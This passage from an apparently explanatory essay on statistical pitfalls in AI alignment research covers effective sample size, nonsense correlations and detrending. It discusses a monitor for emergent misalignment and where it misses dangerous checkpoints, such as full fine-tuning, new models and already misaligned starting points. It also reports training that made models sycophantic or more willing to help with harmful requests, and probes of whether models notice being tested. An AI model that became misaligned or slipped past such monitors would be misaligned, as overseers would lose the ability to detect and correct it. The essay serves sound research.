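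The effective sample size falls from $n$ when $\rho$ is 0 to the number of groups when $\rho$ is 1. The formula for the effective number of judges is the special case of a single group.

Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor for emergent misalignment on 468 checkpoints, 13 from each of 36 runs. If checkpoints of the same run had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8, the 468 would count as $468/10.6$, or about 44, independent ones. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and a value of 0.5 would give 67 and 0.2 would give 138. Saving more checkpoints per run hardly helps when $\rho$ is high. With 1,000 per run and a $\rho$ of 0.8, the effective number would rise only from 44 to 45.

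This formula is for averages. A test of whether two quantities are correlated at all should replace $\rho$ with the product of each quantity's within-group correlation. If both are 0.8, the product is 0.64 and the 468 checkpoints count as about 54 independent ones. A correlation of 0.2 would have a p-value of about 0.00001 with 468 independent checkpoints, but about 0.15 with 54. Both versions are approximations, because neighboring checkpoints are usually more alike than distant ones and two quantities may share a trend over training.

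### A monitor tested on 468 checkpoints

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models on three test datasets, with three random seeds for each of the 12 combinations. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 percent of the model's scorable answers were misaligned. The monitor predicts that percentage from the seven projections and raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6 percent. Separately for each model, the researchers had fitted the monitor to 624 checkpoints from 48 other runs on four calibration datasets.

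The 95 percent intervals in parentheses come from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole runs and keeps all 13 checkpoints of every run drawn:

| Predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions, random forest | 1.8% (0.4 to 3.6) | 2.0% (0.4 to 4.4) |
| Seven trait directions, linear regression | 16.6% (5.8 to 29.6) | 21.1% (7.7 to 39.1) |
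| One "evil" direction, linear regression | 3.7% (0.0 to 9.9) | 25.5% (11.8 to 42.0) |
| Seven main axes of activation movement, linear regression | 18.0% (7.2 to 31.3) | 2.0% (0.4 to 4.1) |
| Distance the average activation moved, random forest | 24.0% (12.2 to 38.9) | 2.0% (0.4 to 4.6) |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it can fit curved relationships. It missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints when given seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, and 43.9 percent when given seven random directions. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, missed only 2.3 percent with the trait directions but raised false alarms for 11.6 percent of safe checkpoints. The calibration data gave no clear reason to prefer the random forest, so its low false-alarm rate is somewhat less certain than the interval suggests.

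Resampling whole runs is much sounder than resampling checkpoints. For the distance moved, treating the 217 dangerous checkpoints as independent would give an interval of about 18 to 30 percent. Resampling runs gives an interval more than twice as wide, which corresponds to an effective sample of about 40 dangerous checkpoints and a within-run correlation of about 0.6.

For the best monitor, resampling runs makes little difference, because its four misses fell in four different runs. But three of those misses came from Gemma's three runs on subtle misinformation, with one checkpoint missed in each. Three of the monitor's five false alarms also came from Llama's three runs on financial advice, one in each. The new seeds seem to have reproduced the same mistakes rather than provided fresh tests. Resampling the 12 model–dataset combinations would account for this repetition, and a rough calculation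 from the published error counts gives an interval of about 0 to 5 percent for the miss rate.

Even that interval describes only the same three test datasets, because resampling can't add datasets that the researchers didn't use. Only two of the three matter for the miss rate, since training on the third, which consists of number sequences, never pushed any model above 6 percent. Those two both contain bad professional advice, including medical advice in one of them, and one of the calibration datasets also contains bad medical advice. The 1.8 percent figure is therefore good evidence about new runs on this kind of advice, but weak evidence about other kinds of harmful data.

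### Three runs are too few to resample

A bootstrap also needs enough groups. Krishnamachari warns that the intervals become too narrow with fewer than about eight. In the matched experiment on extreme sports, Llama's three dangerous runs had misalignment rates of 24.3, 22.9 and 19.4 percent, and Nghiem and colleagues report a bootstrap interval of 19.4 to 24.3 percent. With only three runs, this interval always runs from the lowest value to the highest. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs with repeats, and one of them consists entirely of the lowest run. That is 3.7 percent of draws, more than the 2.5 percent that the method cuts off at each end, and the same is true of the highest run. The standard method based on the $t$ distribution gives a wider interval of 15.9 to 28.5 percent.

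The paper also compares dangerous and harmless training for Llama with a test that counts individual responses, and gets a p-value of $7 \times 10^{-16}$. With three runs per condition, a test that shuffles whole runs can't give a p-value below 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. The conclusion still holds across the four models, because the dangerous run had the higher misalignment rate in all 12 pairs of runs with the same seed and prompts. If the pairs are independent, the p-value is $2/4096$, or 0.0005.

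### New kinds of data and new models

In the calibration runs, the monitor's accuracy depended heavily on whether seeds or datasets were held out. When Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor on two seeds and tested it on the third, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe checkpoints) was 94.7 percent, but it was only 71.7 percent when they held out whole datasets. Most of the errors came from holding out the bad medical advice dataset, where the monitor missed 85 percent of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

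In a later analysis, the researchers pooled eight datasets and removed one type of data at a time from the calibration set. Without any of the three harmful-advice datasets, the monitor missed 7.6 percent of the dangerous checkpoints from those datasets. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0 percent (interval 50 to 84).

Part of the explanation is that a random forest's predictions are averages of the values used to fit it, so they can't exceed the highest of those values. Without the sports data, Qwen and Gemma had no calibration checkpoints above 6 percent, so the monitor could never have raised an alarm for them. Mistral still had 65 dangerous calibration checkpoints, mostly from insecure code and answers to harmful requests, and the monitor missed only 1.9 percent of Mistral's dangerous checkpoints on advice data. The calibration set therefore needs enough dangerous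 examples for each model, though they don't have to be about the same topic. Removing a dataset changes other things too, so Nghiem and colleagues don't treat this limit on predictions as the only cause.

They also fitted a monitor to the four original models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and applied it to two models with 14 billion. For Phi-4, it caught all 49 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms for 7.4 percent of the safe ones. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though the original models included a smaller Qwen 2.5. With a lower alarm threshold chosen using the correct answers, it would still have missed 38.2 percent. Refitting the monitor to Qwen 14B's own calibration runs reduced the misses to 9 of 55, or 16.4 percent, with no false alarms.

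Each of these tests used 117 checkpoints, but together they provide only two observations of whether the monitor works on a new model. One success in two attempts is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 1 to 99 percent.

Changes to the training method also caused problems. The monitor missed 21.7 percent of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of the original models instead of a small set of added ones. It never raised an alarm when fine-tuning started from an already misaligned model, probably because it measures movement away from the starting point. Developers should recalibrate such a monitor after changes like these.

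### What a new seed changes

A random seed determines the chance elements of training. In Nghiem and colleagues' runs, a new seed selects a different sample of 1,000 training examples, but the pretrained model and the source of the examples stay the same. Repeating the runs with new seeds therefore gives no evidence of how the result would change if the developer pretrained the model again.

For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times. Each run had different initial parameters and a different order of training data, while the text, architecture and settings stayed the same. They distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. A single model is enough to support the first kind of claim but not the second, however many tests researchers run on it.

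One of their measurements was itself a correlation. They tested which person each model took a pronoun to refer to in sentences about 60 occupations, then correlated the model's gender bias for each occupation with the actual share of men and women in that job. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining runs. The pretraining seed accounted for a large part of this spread, though training the classifier that interprets the pronouns also contributed.

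A confidence interval calculated from one run would not have shown how much the correlation varies between runs, because it accounts only for the choice of occupations. With 60 occupations, Fisher's 95 percent interval is −0.16 to 0.35 around a correlation of 0.1 and 0.54 to 0.81 around 0.7. Two researchers who each trained the same model on the same text could therefore have published intervals that don't overlap.

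Sellam and colleagues therefore resample runs and test items together, a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. They used it to compare two ways of reducing the bias with text in which they had swapped "he" and "she". The average correlation was 0.192 when they trained on this text from the start and 0.256 when they added it at the end.

| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value for the difference |
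|---|---|
| Pretraining runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Allowing for chance in both the seeds and the occupations, the data don't show that training on the altered text from the start is better. Treating the 60 occupations as fixed would have made the improvement look clear. The effect of the extra training at the end was much clearer. It lowered the correlation from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001 even when both seeds and occupations were resampled. This result was clearer partly because each run could be compared with itself, which removes much of the variation between seeds.

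*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia models, which generate text, whereas BERT only fills in missing words. It used five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. Average accuracy was similar across most seeds, but by the end of training, two runs of the same size typically agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A direction or behavior that depends on particular answers may therefore vary more between seeds than average accuracy does.

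Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters went wrong, with sudden jumps in training loss and lower final accuracy. No run at the smaller sizes did. A random sample of three of the ten large runs would have a 47 percent chance of missing both bad ones. A few seeds can show the ordinary variation between runs but give a poor estimate of how often training fails.

### Ten runs behind 1,540 checkpoints

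Van der Wal and colleagues also tested whether a run's parameters predict its final accuracy. They assigned every checkpoint to one of five states based on statistics such as the average size of the parameters. They then used a linear regression to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of its checkpoints in each state. Each model size has 1,540 checkpoints but only ten final accuracies.

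For the largest models, the regression accounted for 99 percent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.99$). For the four smaller sizes, $R^2$ was 0.75, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03. The five counts used as predictors always add up to 154, so at most four of them can vary freely. Four useless predictors fitted to ten runs give an average $R^2$ of $4/9$, or 0.44, which is close to the average of 0.46 for the four smaller sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues rightly treat only the largest size as predictable.

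Even the 0.99 depends heavily on the two failed runs, because the regression mostly has to separate them from the eight normal ones. Identifying failed runs could still be useful, but reliable predictions required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computing time.

The same paper reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes for three measures of how models represent language, all with p-values below 0.001. Each correlation pools many checkpoints and seven tasks. Models of any size do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, and most improve over training, so high correlations are almost guaranteed. These correlations show that small and large models develop similarly on average, but not that a particular small run predicts a particular large one.

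### Models with common ancestors

Treating each model as one observation doesn't guarantee independence either, because many public models are fine-tuned from a few others. Two models fine-tuned from the same one share most of what it learned in pretraining. For example, the ten models on which Mehri and Schütze repeated their experiment include both Qwen3.5-9B and its base version.

Developers don't always disclose where a model came from, but it can often be inferred from the parameters. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether two models started from separate random parameters. The test relies on the fact that some layers contain thousands of interchangeable units, which can be reordered along with their connections without changing the model's output. If two models had separate random starts, there is no reason for the first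 unit of one to resemble the first unit of the other, whereas fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in the same order.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other to maximize total similarity. It then calculates the Spearman correlation between the positions of the paired units. For unrelated models the pairing is random, which gives an exact p-value for each layer. The test then combines these across layers.

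Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, from six separate starting points. The test detected all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The p-values for Llama 2 and its descendants were too small for the computer to represent, even for Llemma, which had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2. Comparing what the models write is much less reliable. By one measure, Llama 2's outputs differed more from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of two unrelated models.

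The number of related pairs is enough to estimate an effective sample size. If $n$ models include $P$ related pairs with a correlation of $\rho$, and all other pairs are independent, the same reasoning as before gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{n + 2P\rho}$$

With 21 models, 69 related pairs and an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.8, the effective sample size is 3.4, so a plain average over the 21 models would be about as precise as an average over three or four independent ones. This is fewer than the six starting points because the largest family dominates the average. Averaging within each family first, and then across families, would bring the number close to six.

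Two models can pass the test without being statistically independent. Zhu and colleagues count models as independent if their initial parameters were, even if both learned from the same text or one learned from the other's outputs. When they trained two models on the same data from different random starts, the test correctly treated them as unrelated. Two such models could still behave very much alike in a study of sycophancy. Researchers should therefore group models by known ancestry and check whether the result changes when they group them by developer or training data.

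## Why do two quantities measured along one training run correlate?

Many measurements change steadily across the checkpoints of a training run. Any two that rise throughout training will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. Using the effective sample size instead of the number of checkpoints gives a more realistic p-value but does not change the correlation.

### Nonsense correlations

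The statistician Udny Yule described the problem in *Why do we sometimes get nonsense-correlations between time-series?* (1926). In England and Wales between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate both happened to fall, and their correlation was 0.95.

Suppose two quantities each follow a straight line over training, plus independent noise. They correlate because both change with training time. If the linear trend accounts for 80 percent of the variance in each, the expected correlation is about 0.80, or −0.80 if one rises and the other falls.

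Two unrelated quantities can correlate even without a steady trend. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step, equally likely to go up or down. Such a series can drift far from its starting point and stay there for a long time. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of independent random walks with 50 points each. The standard test found a significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs, instead of the intended 5 percent.

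Chance correlations between independent random walks stay large even when the series are long. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, calculated that the Pearson correlation between two long independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49. Just five independent pairs of observations would give about the same spread, even if the walks have thousands of points.

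### Why shuffling fails

Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, asked whether distance correlation, a more general measure that also detects curved relationships, avoids the problem. Distance correlation ranges from 0 to 1, and for two unrelated quantities it approaches 0 as the number of independent observations grows. They calculated it for simulated random walks and for the steps of those walks, then tested further simulated pairs by shuffling one series.

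| Length of series | Average distance correlation, walks | Average distance correlation, steps | False positives, walks | False positives, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.504 | 0.173 | 94.0% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 0.512 | 0.078 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.503 | 0.039 | 100% | 5.0% |

The average for random walks stays near 0.50 because each step affects every later value. A longer walk therefore adds observations that depend on the earlier ones.

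A shuffling test assumes that, if two series were unrelated, every order of the values would be equally likely. For a random walk, this holds for its steps but not for its values, which change gradually. Shuffling the values makes them jump around, so the test compares the correlation between two gradual series with correlations between a gradual series and a jagged one. As the series get longer, the shuffled correlations shrink toward zero but the observed correlation doesn't. Zhu and Xie prove that the false-positive rate approaches 100 percent. Training curves aren't exact random walks, but their values also carry over from one checkpoint to the next, so shuffling checkpoints within a run is unsafe for the same reason.

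### Two unrelated rising series

Suppose a team measures a projection and a trait score at nine checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| Trait score | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| Change in projection | | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Change in trait score | | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

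The projection and the trait score have a correlation of 0.99, and the standard test gives a p-value below one in a million. But the changes in the two quantities have a correlation of exactly zero. Whether the projection rises by 1 or by 3, the trait score rises by 2 half the time and by 6 half the time. The residuals from a straight line fitted to each series also have a low correlation, 0.13.

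### What correlating changes costs

Taking differences between checkpoints (differencing) removes a steady trend and turns a random walk into independent steps. It also makes measurement error a much larger share of the variance. Suppose the true change from one checkpoint to the next has a variance of 1, and each measurement has an error variance of 4. A measured change contains two errors, so its variance is $1 + 8 = 9$ and its reliability is 1/9. If the true changes in two such quantities were perfectly correlated, their measured changes would correlate at only 0.11. Taking changes over ten checkpoints instead of one would raise the reliability to $10/18 = 0.56$ if the true changes are independent, but it leaves fewer changes to correlate.

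Zhu and Xie point out that differencing also changes the question from levels to increments. A projection could predict the overall level of a trait but not its short-term fluctuations. It could also predict changes that appear several checkpoints later, which a correlation between simultaneous changes would miss.

Researchers can look for such delays by shifting one series against the other, but the result may depend on their settings. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) relates a measure of a model's path through training to its loss on new data. The loss appears to change first when the measurement window is short, but the path measure appears to change first when the window is long. The order alone is therefore weak evidence that one drives the other. Reporting the strongest of many lags also requires the same correction as searching over layers.

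### What removing the trend costs

Detrending can remove a real effect. Suppose harmful training data steadily push a model along the "evil" direction, and this movement steadily makes it more misaligned. Subtracting a linear trend from both series leaves little except measurement noise, so the correlation disappears. A single run isn't enough to distinguish this case from two unrelated trends. Training other copies on different data helps because the two quantities should then rise more in some runs than in others, and we can check whether they do so in the same runs.

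Detrending can also remove too little. For long independent random walks, subtracting a straight line from each reduces the standard deviation of their correlation only from 0.49 to about 0.37. A straight line also can't remove a curved trend that the two quantities share. Partial correlation controlling linearly for training step has the same limits, because it is the same calculation as correlating the linearly detrended quantities. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) reports detrended correlations, a regression that includes training step, and a partial correlation controlling for step, which are three forms of the same check if the detrending is linear.

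The detrending method can itself create a correlation. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) tested whether fluctuations in an image classifier's loss were independent from one epoch to the next (an epoch is one pass through the training data). After subtracting a five-epoch moving average, the correlation between neighboring epochs was −0.298. This is not evidence against independence, because pure noise gives −0.30 after the same treatment. Subtracting an average that includes the neighbors makes each value depend on them. When a straight line was subtracted instead, the correlation was −0.025, close to the −0.021 that noise produces. Running simulated noise through the same analysis can reveal such artifacts and takes little compute.

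### One correlation per run

Another remedy is to calculate one correlation within each run and treat it as a single observation, so the 17 OLMo-3 checkpoints of Moskvoretskii and colleagues would count as one observation. This prevents pseudo-replication but doesn't remove drift. Random walks produce positive correlations in some runs and negative ones in others, so the average across runs tends toward zero. But two quantities that rise in every run will correlate positively in every run, and adding runs won't change that. Researchers therefore also need to difference or detrend the data within each run before calculating its correlation.

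Another option is to compare each run with a shifted copy of itself. In a circular shift, the researcher moves one series along in time and puts the values that fall off the end back at the beginning. This keeps neighboring values in order except at the join, whereas shuffling destroys that order. The researcher has to remove trends first, because two unrelated straight lines correlate perfectly and every shifted copy gives a lower correlation, so the test would always find a relationship.

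In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) used circular shifts to find when two small networks with almost identical starting parameters begin to behave differently. In each window of 20 epochs, they removed the linear trend from both accuracy curves and compared the curves' correlation with the correlations from 250 random shifts. But a 20-epoch window has only 19 different shifts, so the 250 draws repeat the same few values and the p-value can't properly fall below 1/20. Circular shifts work better with long series because they allow more distinct shifts.

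A researcher can also correlate the projection from one run with the trait score from another. If that correlation is as high as the one within a run, the course of training common to both runs is enough to explain the within-run correlation. Separate runs can develop very similarly. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), the log-probabilities that models assigned to words correlated at 0.93 or more across seeds and across three architectures at every step from 80 onward.

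This test cannot distinguish an effect that works identically in every run from a course common to all runs, so it detects only what is specific to a run. It also needs several runs. With three runs, there are six ways to match the projections with the trait scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. With five runs, it is 1/120.

### A study of 90 fine-tuning runs

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) combine several of these remedies in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* During fine-tuning, a model's accuracy on its training data often keeps rising after its accuracy on new data has leveled off. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the gap between the two grows as the model relies more on details specific to individual examples.

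For each of 128 fixed training examples, they calculated how sensitive the loss was to each of a set of parameters and converted the results into shares that add up to 1. Their predictor is the average squared distance between an example's shares and the mean shares over all examples. It is zero when every example depends on the parameters in the same proportions. They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, five times each, and correlated the predictor with the accuracy gap separately in each of the 90 runs.

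| What they correlated within each run | Average correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.841 | 90 of 90 |
| Levels, linear trend removed | 0.772 | 89 of 90 |
| Levels, quadratic trend removed | 0.468 | 82 of 90 |
| Levels, logarithmic trend removed | 0.435 | 79 of 90 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 of 90 |

Removing the two curved trends reduces the correlation by almost half, but removing a linear trend hardly changes it, so a paper that reported only linear detrending would have understated the effect of shared drift. The remaining correlation is positive in most runs, and the changes agree, so a smooth common trend is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The result is weakest for Qwen3-1.7B, where the correlation after removing a logarithmic trend averages 0.308 and is not positive in seven of 30 runs.

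Li and colleagues treat each run as a replicate, but the 90 runs come from only 18 combinations of model and task. Averaging within each combination would leave 18 results. If the claim is about new tasks, averaging within each task would leave six.

They also tested the explanation experimentally on an image model and constructed data. When they made the examples' gradients more similar in size, the accuracy gap narrowed by a median of 0.5 percentage points if they began at the start of training, and by 11.8 points if they began when training accuracy reached 87.5 percent. In a follow-up with five runs, the gap narrowed mainly because training accuracy fell by 5.4 points, while accuracy on new data fell by 1.0 point. This supports the idea that differences between examples contribute to the gap, but the intervention did not produce a better model.

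### Trait hitchhiking: a correlation with a derivation

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* examines reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Traits that the reward doesn't target can change too, if they happen to be more common in rewarded answers. The paper derives an equation for the change in a trait's average score $T$ during an update:

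$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $s$ is the trait score of a response, $\omega$ is the probability of that response after the update divided by its probability before, and $\Delta s$ is any change in the score of the same response. Biologists call this the Price equation. Suppose a sycophantic response scores 1 and has a probability of 20 percent, and the only alternative scores 0. If an update raises that probability to 30 percent, $\omega$ is 1.5 for the sycophantic response and 0.875 for the other. The covariance is $0.2 \times 1.5 - 0.2 = 0.10$, which equals the increase in the average score.

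In the main test on model internals, the traits were sparse autoencoder features in a two-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve arithmetic word problems. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the score of a given response couldn't change and the second term was zero. They selected the five features most positively correlated with reward and the five most negatively correlated. With 20 updates, these ten features give 200 pairs of predicted and measured changes per run.

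Across three seeds, the correlations were 0.987, 0.980 and 0.971. The largest changes came early, so the researchers repeated the calculation without the first three updates. The average correlation fell only from 0.979 to 0.969. The design also avoids two common problems by comparing changes instead of levels and by taking the predicted and measured changes from separate samples of responses, so that they share no sampling error.

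The 200 points are not independent, since all ten features in an update are measured on the same responses. Taking one correlation per run and using the $t$ distribution on Fisher's scale gives an interval of 0.95 to 0.99. Three seeds are enough here because their results are so similar, but they share the same model, task and ten features, so the interval applies only to new runs of this experiment.

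Three seeds provide much weaker evidence about outcomes that vary more between runs. In another experiment, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to each arithmetic problem and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right 75 percent of the time, two of three models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. That result is compatible with anywhere from 9 to 99 percent of training runs ending this way.

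Unlike a correlation, the derivation predicts the size of each change. If the sampling is accurate, a graph of predicted against measured changes should have a slope of 1. The three slopes were 0.944, 1.037 and 1.084. An unrelated quantity that drifted during training could also produce a high correlation, but there would be no reason for its slope to be 1. But the equation is true by definition, so the close match mainly confirms that the researchers estimated its terms well. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the updated model, so the paper describes the method as accounting for changes and says that forecasting them would need further assumptions.

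The second term matters for anyone who tracks projections. When the researchers trained all layers, one feature's average score fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates of the first run. Training favored responses with more of the feature, which raised the average by about 0.10, but the model's activations for the same text also changed, which lowered the average by about 0.15. A projection can likewise fall while the model writes more of the responses that used to have high projections.

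### A disputed failure to replicate

*Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model's path through fine-tuning changes direction abruptly around the time it becomes misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At each step $t$ they calculated the cosine similarity between two displacements, from the adapter's current position to its position five steps earlier and to its position five steps later. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1.

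Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200 of the first phase that didn't match the rise in misaligned answers, and they found no such spike in the later phases. The similarity rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They concluded that the path does not reliably show when misalignment begins.

Nadaf, who argues that emergent misalignment has an identifiable basis inside the model, objects that this comparison has no seeds, null model or significance test. Rao and colleagues also left out points where the adapter had moved less than a set distance, which affects what the graph shows. Nadaf adds that an adapter's path gives no information about activation directions in a model before fine-tuning.

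These objections are fair, although the safe phases provide an informal comparison, since the similarity fluctuated there too. One run without a matching spike refutes the claim that the signature always appears, but not the claim that it usually does. A null model is also important because the similarity can rise without a change of direction. If the adapter's movement is partly steady and partly random, the expected similarity is roughly the negative of the steady part's share of the squared distance, so it rises from about −0.9 to −0.3 when that share falls from 90 to 30 percent.

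A few more runs could settle much of this. Each phase lasted about 700 steps, and Rao and colleagues measured behavior every 25 steps. If a spike were equally likely at any step, it would fall within 25 steps of the onset of misalignment about 7 percent of the time. Three matches in three runs would then have a probability of about 0.0004. But the learning-rate schedule could make both events likely at the same stage of training, so each run needs a counterpart trained on harmless advice with the same schedule.

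## Would the relationship hold for new traits, datasets and models?

A correlation can pass every check described so far and still apply only to the traits, datasets and models in one study. Researchers who measure evil, humor and sycophancy usually want to draw conclusions about traits in general, and rarely about the particular 50 training examples they used for each. In that case, their traits and datasets are samples from larger sets, and different samples could have given a different result.

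### Words, prompts and traits as samples

Psychologists ran into this problem when studying words. Suppose 50 people each read the same 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and nouns and verbs in general take equally long to read. Reading times still differ from word to word, say with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, so the two lists will typically differ by about 9 milliseconds by chance. Everyone reads the same lists, so this accidental difference affects every person's results. If single reading times vary randomly with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, a test that treats the people as a sample but the words as fixed will find a significant difference in about 40 percent of such experiments. With 200 people the figure rises to about 65 percent, because averaging over more people measures the accidental difference more precisely.

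Herbert H. Clark named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Treating the words as fixed allows a conclusion about those 40 words, but not about nouns and verbs in general. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found false-positive rates at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. They also found that the corrected tests were too cautious when words differed little. In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, Baayen instead recommends multilevel models, which treat people and words as samples at the same time.

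According to a later reply to Clark, summarized in Schuurman (2011), matching the words across conditions or rotating them through the conditions removes much of the bias. Comparing a trait direction with a random direction on the same traits has a similar advantage, because differences between the traits affect both results.

In research on language models, prompts often take the place of words. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a method for measuring whether a model represents that it is being tested. The method finds a direction by taking the usual difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that read like ordinary use. The model's score is how well that direction separates new prompts of the two kinds.

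Noël wrote six phrasings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and scored four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the pairs, and was positive for 21 and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both their correlations fall within this range.

Correlations across four models vary a lot by chance, but the choice of test items doesn't explain these differences. Two separate halves of the items gave similar slopes (a reliability of 0.87). Only 0.8 percent of the variance in scores came from consistent differences between models. A ranking based on one pair of phrasings had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited phrasings to 0.54. The reliability was as high as 0.26 in another model family, so the exact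 figures don't carry over. But the number of phrasings matters most, so a study with one phrasing effectively has a sample of one, even if it uses thousands of test items.

### How differences between traits create a correlation

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on three datasets for each of three traits. The table shows two possible sets of results:

| Trait | Projections | Trait scores, case 1 | Trait scores, case 2 |
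|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 10 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Humor | 5, 6, 7 | 40, 50, 40 | 50, 40, 30 |
| Sycophancy | 9, 10, 11 | 70, 80, 70 | 80, 70, 60 |
| **Correlation within each trait** | | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| **Correlation across all nine runs** | | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The pooled correlation is high in both cases because sycophancy has larger projections and higher scores than evil. That difference between the traits may mean very little, since projections on different directions can differ in typical size and a judge may use a stricter rubric for one trait than for another. Subtracting each trait's average from its projections and scores before pooling gives a correlation of 0 in the first case and −1 in the second. A developer who wants to know which dataset will make a model more sycophantic needs this within-trait correlation.

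### Side effects among 24 traits

The study by Hunter and colleagues discussed earlier, on how pushing a model toward one trait affects others, is a large real example. They pushed models toward each of 24 traits with four methods: an instruction in the system prompt, eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with the judge's trait score as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used two of the methods on only two models each, so there were 240 runs, one for each combination of trait, method and model they tested.

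The side effect of training trait A on trait B is the change in B's average score, on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100. Hunter and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning:

| Basis for the prediction | Spearman correlation with measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for trait A in the same model | 0.58 |
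| The average effect on B of training other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on trait A in the same model | 0.42 |
| The best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of training B on A | 0.18 |

The drift prediction uses no information about trait A, yet its correlation is as high as the one for system prompts, which were available for only two of the three models. The 0.58 correlation for system prompts therefore doesn't show that they reveal anything specific to the trained trait. One could test this by subtracting each measured trait's average side effect in each model and correlating what is left. The 0.71 correlation should be checked the same way, since drift may be similar across models.

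Drift also appears in activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and measured how each run shifted the average activation. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, largely because the shifts shared a component about half as long as a typical shift. Once the researchers removed this component, the shifts for traits expected to be opposites were no more opposed than those for random pairs (p = 0.68).

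Pooling hides other differences too. For predictions from human personality, the correlation was 0.32 to 0.35 in each of the three models, but it varied widely between traits. It was −0.14 for side effects on self-preservation, and between 0.49 and 0.71 for side effects on narcissism and three other traits. For the side effects of training cooperation, it was −0.44, because that training made the models less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests. For other predictors, the correlation depended heavily on the model. Predictions from example answers in the prompt correlated with the effects of fine-tuning at 0.67 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, but at only 0.16 in the post-trained version.

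The results also apply only to traits that this kind of training can change, because Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 runs that barely changed the trait they targeted. Fine-tuning failed to raise neuroticism in any of the three models, and failed to raise agreeableness or care for users in two.

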